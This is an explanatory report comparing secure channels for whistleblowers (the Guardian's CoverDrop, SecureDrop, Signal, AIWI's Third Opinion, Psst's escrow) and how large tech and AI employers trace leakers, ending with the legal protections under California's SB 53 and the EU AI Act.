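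### What a seized phone reveals

SecureDrop tries to leave nothing on the source's computer, while CoverDrop puts an encrypted vault on the phone of everyone who uses the Guardian app. The app creates the vault when a reader first opens it, using a random passphrase that nobody knows. A source who sets up Secure Messaging gets a vault of the same size, and the app updates the file's date at every launch for sources and ordinary readers alike. An investigator who examines the phone once can't tell which kind of vault it holds.

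The screens also don't reveal whether someone has used the messaging feature. The University of Cambridge said at the launch that the opening page always offers the same two choices, "Get started" and "Check your message vault", even to someone who already has messages. Entering a wrong passphrase brings up a notice that a failed attempt doesn't mean the vault has ever been used. A source under pressure can therefore plausibly deny having written to a journalist.

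The passphrase has only three words on iPhones and on Android phones with a suitable security chip. The list has 7,776 words, so there are

7,776^3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^11

possible passphrases. A fast computer could get through that many quickly, but each guess needs a secret that can't leave the phone's chip, and takes about a second. Trying them all would take nearly 15,000 years. The designers estimate that about half of Android phones lack such a chip, and these get five words.

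The deniability has limits, most of which Hugenroth and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who copies the phone's storage twice can compare the vaults and may see that the contents have changed. The designers assume that a source would notice a seizure and reset the phone afterwards. Spyware that records the screen defeats the system. A dishonest Guardian could also defeat it, since anyone with the CoverNode's keys can pick out the real messages as they arrive.

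A less technical weakness is that the app gives less cover to people who weren't already Guardian readers. Luke Hoyland, who leads the Guardian's investigations and reporting developers, told Tobitt that quite a lot of people were probably downloading the app to get in touch, and that many tips came from the United States and Australia, although the app is most popular in Britain and Europe. App stores keep records of downloads, so a first download shortly before a leak is a clue, just as a new Signal account is. Hackaday's *Secure Communication Buried In A News App* (2026) praised the design, but readers commented that an oppressive government could treat having the app as evidence of guilt. That objection is strong where the Guardian is banned or rarely read, but weak in London.

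### The audit and the first year

The security firm 7ASecurity examined CoverDrop in January and February 2024, more than a year before the launch. Its *Pentest Report* lists 33 issues, which six auditors found in 44 working days. Seven were medium-severity vulnerabilities and the other 26 were recommendations for hardening the system. In one case, the Android app didn't ask for the passphrase again when a user returned to an open conversation, so anyone who picked up the unlocked phone could read it. Open Technology Fund, which paid for the audit, reports in *About CoverDrop* that there were no critical or high-severity findings, and that the developers fixed all seven vulnerabilities and dealt with 21 of the recommendations.

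However, the auditors tested reference versions of the apps, not the Guardian's own. The journalists' software was still in development, so the auditors tested a temporary arrangement based on Signal. They recommended a fuller review once the developers had made the changes, and further tests at least once a year. The Open Technology Fund describes the CoverNode as running inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps keys from intruders. Hugenroth and colleagues still listed this as planned work in June 2025, so it's safer not to count on it.

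Almost everything known about the use of Secure Messaging since its launch comes from the Guardian. Hoyland said in March 2026 that the tips were "orders of magnitude better" than those from any other platform, and that they had led to many stories, some on the front page. The newspaper gave no figures, and it wouldn't name any of the stories in case this helped someone identify a source. That policy is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the claims.

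The interface may matter as much as the cryptography. The Guardian's designers show sources what a useful first message looks like, with names, dates and places, and keep the set-up just long enough to put off spammers. They couldn't test it on real whistleblowers, so they asked staff to act out an invented scandal. The staff thought "secure inbox" sounded insecure, so the designers changed it to "secure message vault". The Guardian is now working with Cambridge and The Signals Network, a whistleblower charity, to interview real whistleblowers.

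The Guardian's Secure Messaging code is free for other newsrooms to use. As of March 2026 none was believed to have adopted it, although several had copied it and some were in talks with the Guardian. It would protect sources less well at a small publication, because an app with 5,000 readers can hide a source among only 5,000 people.

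## Which channel suits an insider at a large technology company?

An employer can search its own devices and logs and question people to find a leaker, all without breaking any encryption. The five channels mostly guard against people who intercept traffic or seize servers, so an insider's safety depends at least as much on what the employer can already see as on the choice of channel.

### Work devices, personal phones and interviews

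No tip line can protect a message on a device that someone else controls. Software that records a work laptop's screen captures the words as the source types them, before Signal encrypts them. Tor Browser also can't hide a visit from the computer it runs on. Freedom of the Press Foundation's baseline advice therefore starts with staying off workplace devices, accounts and networks. The foundation also advises sources to avoid channels their employer can probably see, such as Facebook groups and X, and to tell as few people as possible.

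Andrew Aude, an iOS engineer at Apple, apparently used his work phone to contact reporters. Apple sued him in California in March 2024 for leaking details of unreleased products and internal policies. 9to5Mac's *Apple sues former iOS engineer for leaking Journal app, Vision Pro details* quotes the complaint at length. According to Apple, data from his company iPhone showed over 1,400 encrypted communications with one Wall Street Journal reporter in four months, and over 10,000 text messages to a reporter at The Information. He had saved screenshots of his conversations. When Apple interviewed him in November 2023, he allegedly went to the bathroom and deleted evidence from the phone, including the Signal app. Apple cited the deletion as confirmation of his guilt.

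The two sides settled and the court dismissed the case in February 2025, so no court ruled on Apple's account. Aude admitted sharing confidential information with journalists in a public apology that said "Leaking was not worth it." 9to5Mac's *Former iOS engineer sued by Apple issues apology as lawsuit is dismissed* suggests that the settlement probably required the apology. The terms are secret, and it is unclear whether either side paid the other, according to heise online's *Ex-employee apologizes to Apple over leaks*. Aude leaked product news rather than reporting wrongdoing, but a whistleblower who used a work phone would leave the same kind of evidence.

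A personal phone is safer than a company phone, though perhaps not if it is also used for work. In a lawsuit reported by Fortune (2024), Apple manager Amar Bhakta alleged that the company claims broad rights to search personal devices that employees use for work. Employees at any company can check what they agreed to and which of their employer's apps they have installed.

An employer can also ask to see an insider's phone. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the three fired researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI's security team called them into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and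 then asked to see their Signal chats. Some of them had reportedly exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. All three deny breaking any rules. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported their warning that the firings may have a "chilling" effect on other employees.

Disappearing messages don't help much if an employer asks an employee to unlock their phone in a meeting. The other person's name can stay in the chat list after the messages are gone, and refusing to unlock the phone may put the employee's job at risk.

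### Twelve people and one document

Suppose twelve people open a confidential document and a newspaper then publishes it. If the access log is complete and none of the twelve showed the document to anyone else, the employer has at most twelve suspects, whether the source used SecureDrop, Signal or mail. If the log also shows that only three of them exported the file, and the published copy is clearly an export, the number of suspects falls to three. A record of one of those three visiting a tip line from a work laptop would probably end the search.

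A good channel adds nothing to this evidence, but it can't remove any. What the source sends and what the newsroom prints may matter more than the channel. If 200 people heard the same fact at a staff meeting, a story that reports the fact without the document leaves about 200 suspects. Logs can also mislead. If three other people exported the document, but the source photographed it on a screen and the newspaper retyped the text, an employer that looks only at exports will suspect those three innocent people.

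Investigators used to need some time to work out who had access to leaked information. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team feeds news articles into an internal ChatGPT with access to company documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system finds files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

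### Someone unsure whether a concern is sound

An engineer who notices that their company has dropped a safety test may not know whether that is normal in the industry. Asking an outside expert directly could look like a leak, as the OpenAI dismissals show, and a newspaper isn't a good place to ask.

*Third Opinion*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes a service that lets insiders put questions to independent experts. AIWI, which supports employees of AI companies who want to raise concerns, runs the service on its own GlobaLeaks server in Germany, reachable only through Tor. The insider submits a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that identifies them or their employer. AIWI's staff help refine the question, usually in an anonymous call with the camera off, and then look for experts to answer it. The insider has a say in who sees the question,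 and logs back in to read the answers and ask more. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, whose company doesn't publish its safety evaluations. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" With AIWI's help, he instead asks what should determine whether a lab publishes them and what other leading labs have done publicly. The answers take about three weeks. Tom can then argue for a policy change at work without having told anyone outside what his company does.

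The service works less well for unusual problems, because a question detailed enough to get a specific answer may point to the few people who could have asked it. AIWI suggests that insiders consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out who sent it. It also suggests that they disguise their writing style with a language model running on their own computer.

AIWI calls the tool end-to-end encrypted, but GlobaLeaks is not end-to-end encrypted in the usual sense. Leaving out confidential details still limits the harm if someone breaks into the server.

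### Someone who wants a lawyer or allies

Psst, the support organisation whose digital safe runs on Hush Line's software, gives insiders two options on its *Safe* page. They can ask for free legal help, which Psst aims to provide within three business days, or deposit what they know and ask Psst to contact them only if someone else raises a similar concern. Insiders can stay anonymous either way. Psst tells visitors to leave the page if they are on a work device or network, or if their own device has any of their employer's software on it.

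The second route is information escrow, which holds a report back until a condition is met, such as a second report about the same company. It addresses what Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson calls the first-mover problem, in which several colleagues may share a worry without knowing it because nobody wants to speak first. Depositors choose their industry, employer and subject from drop-down lists. Psst's lawyers look for matches and introduce two people only if both agree.

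A group is also harder to punish. Psst represented several former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies, and Gibson told Time that Microsoft couldn't immediately identify who the information came from.

The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* gives figures for Psst's first year. Psst received roughly 100 requests for support, including submissions from 55 employees to a test version of the safe, and found at least one match. Gibson said that most people had wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, so the pool of waiting reports was presumably small. So far, the evidence that people want lawyers is much stronger than the evidence that escrow brings colleagues together. A match also needs two people at the same company to have heard of Psst, and Gibson admits that few know about the feature.

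A depositor has to trust Psst's lawyers, who can decrypt what is in the safe. A company could sue to get the key. Legal privilege, which keeps lawyer-client communications confidential, should help Psst resist, but only against opponents who respect the law. Psst can't reply through the safe, so follow-up conversations have to move to an app such as Signal.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototypes that would reduce this need for trust. Its Rendezvous Protocol splits each encrypted report into fragments on independent servers, which release them only when enough matching reports have arrived. Until then, even the intended recipient can't read the report. Psst still lists automated matching as a feature of future versions.

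The same lab has worked on ways for anonymous depositors to prove they work at the company. In one method, the depositor uses their work email account to send a harmless-looking grocery list with a unique code hidden in it. A colleague who sees the message may suspect nothing, but it leaves a record on the employer's system, which FPF and Psst tell sources to avoid. An insider with a cautious employer might be better off letting a lawyer check their credentials privately.

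### Someone with documents for the press

Anonymous disclosure through journalists seems to be common. AIWI reviewed 22 cases at AI and big technology companies, chosen from more than 70. Six involved named insiders. In the other 16, from March 2025 to February 2026, insiders spoke to journalists anonymously. The review can't be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out people whose tips went nowhere and people whose employers caught them quietly.

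SecureDrop is the best of the main options for sending a set of documents. It accepts large files, doesn't put an app or a contact on the source's phone, and doesn't give the newsroom the source's name, so the newsroom can't reveal it. Two of its weaknesses matter less against an employer than against a state. A company normally can't see that someone used Tor at home, and it would have to break into the newsroom's server to read submissions as they arrive.

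Secure Messaging is better for someone who has a story to tell but no files to send, especially if their employer might ask to see their phone, because they can plausibly deny having used the service. But it reaches only the Guardian.

Signal is the fastest channel, and it works with almost any reporter. Its weakness here is the chat list on the source's own phone, which a username doesn't hide. It therefore better suits someone whose contact with journalists wouldn't look strange, or who is unlikely to face an interview like the ones at OpenAI.

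Whichever channel the insider uses, the documents themselves can identify them. Freedom of the Press Foundation suggests sending a screenshot instead of the original file, because a screenshot doesn't carry the file's metadata. It will still show clues in the text, such as wording that differs between copies. Mailing a printout avoids the internet, but many printers add nearly invisible dots that can identify the document and when it was printed. The US Postal Service also scans the outside of each parcel.

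SecureDrop is arguably more than most corporate sources need. A government is unlikely to hunt for the typical corporate whistleblower, and Signal on an ordinary phone already encrypts messages too well for an employer to break. Much of SecureDrop's design also concerns the newsroom's side. The journalist gets an air-gapped computer, while the source, who usually has more to lose, gets instructions and may skip Tails. It is fair to criticize this split in equipment, but the air gap also protects earlier sources' files from malware, and Tor mainly protects the source.

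Freedom of the Press Foundation asks what resources an investigator would have in a particular case, how likely an investigation is, and what would happen to the source. At a large AI company, the risk is high on all three counts. The company has a security team and unusually good search tools, and a single article about a new OpenAI model reportedly led to the inquiry that ended in the three dismissals. The financial stakes can be very large. AIWI reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, when he left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise it. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two court cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed.

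Signal on a clean personal phone is probably enough for someone describing a problem that hundreds of colleagues know about. It is a poor choice for someone leaking a confidential document that twelve people opened, because the employer has good reason to investigate and few suspects. SecureDrop would leave less for the employer to find on the phone, but there would still be only twelve suspects.

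### Legal protection depends on the recipient

Technical anonymity and legal protection don't always go together. An anonymous leak to a newspaper may never be traced, but it may give the source no legal defence if it is. A signed report to a regulator reveals the source's name, but may make it illegal to fire them for reporting. This is not legal advice, and a lawyer who knows the person's contract and circumstances may reach a different conclusion.

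California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, lists who may receive a protected report. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a US government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains how the immunity works.

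| Recipient | On SB 53's list? | Trade-secret immunity? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Yes | Not relevant, as the information stays in the company |
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Yes, for a suspected violation of law |
| A federal authority | Yes | Yes, for a suspected violation of law |
| The source's lawyer | No | Yes, for a suspected violation of law |
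| A journalist | No | No |
| An outside safety researcher | No | No |

SB 53 doesn't list the press among the recipients of protected disclosures. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The law also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety testing.

SB 53's "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. They can report a danger that breaks no law, but only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, to the government or to someone in the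 company with authority to deal with it.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that a protected report contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. That rule favours the employee, but someone who reported anonymously may struggle to show that the company knew they had made the report.

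Large developers must also provide an internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company has to update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. However, the Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably work out who made a report, since few people may have access to the channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop them from trying. If the company identifies and punishes an employee who reported in good faith but lacked "reasonable cause" for the concern, the employee may also have no claim under SB 53. AIWI's advice to see a lawyer before raising anything internally therefore seems sound.

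California doesn't require the Attorney General's channel to be anonymous or confidential, but the European Union's AI Office runs an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can send documents, answer questions and follow the progress of their report without giving a name. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors and shareholders, as well as employees and managers, among those who can use the channel.

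The tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection for its users was to begin only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. That protection might do little for someone who works in California, since SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators. The AI Office has a separate complaint form, but it is not anonymous and requires the sender's identity and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.
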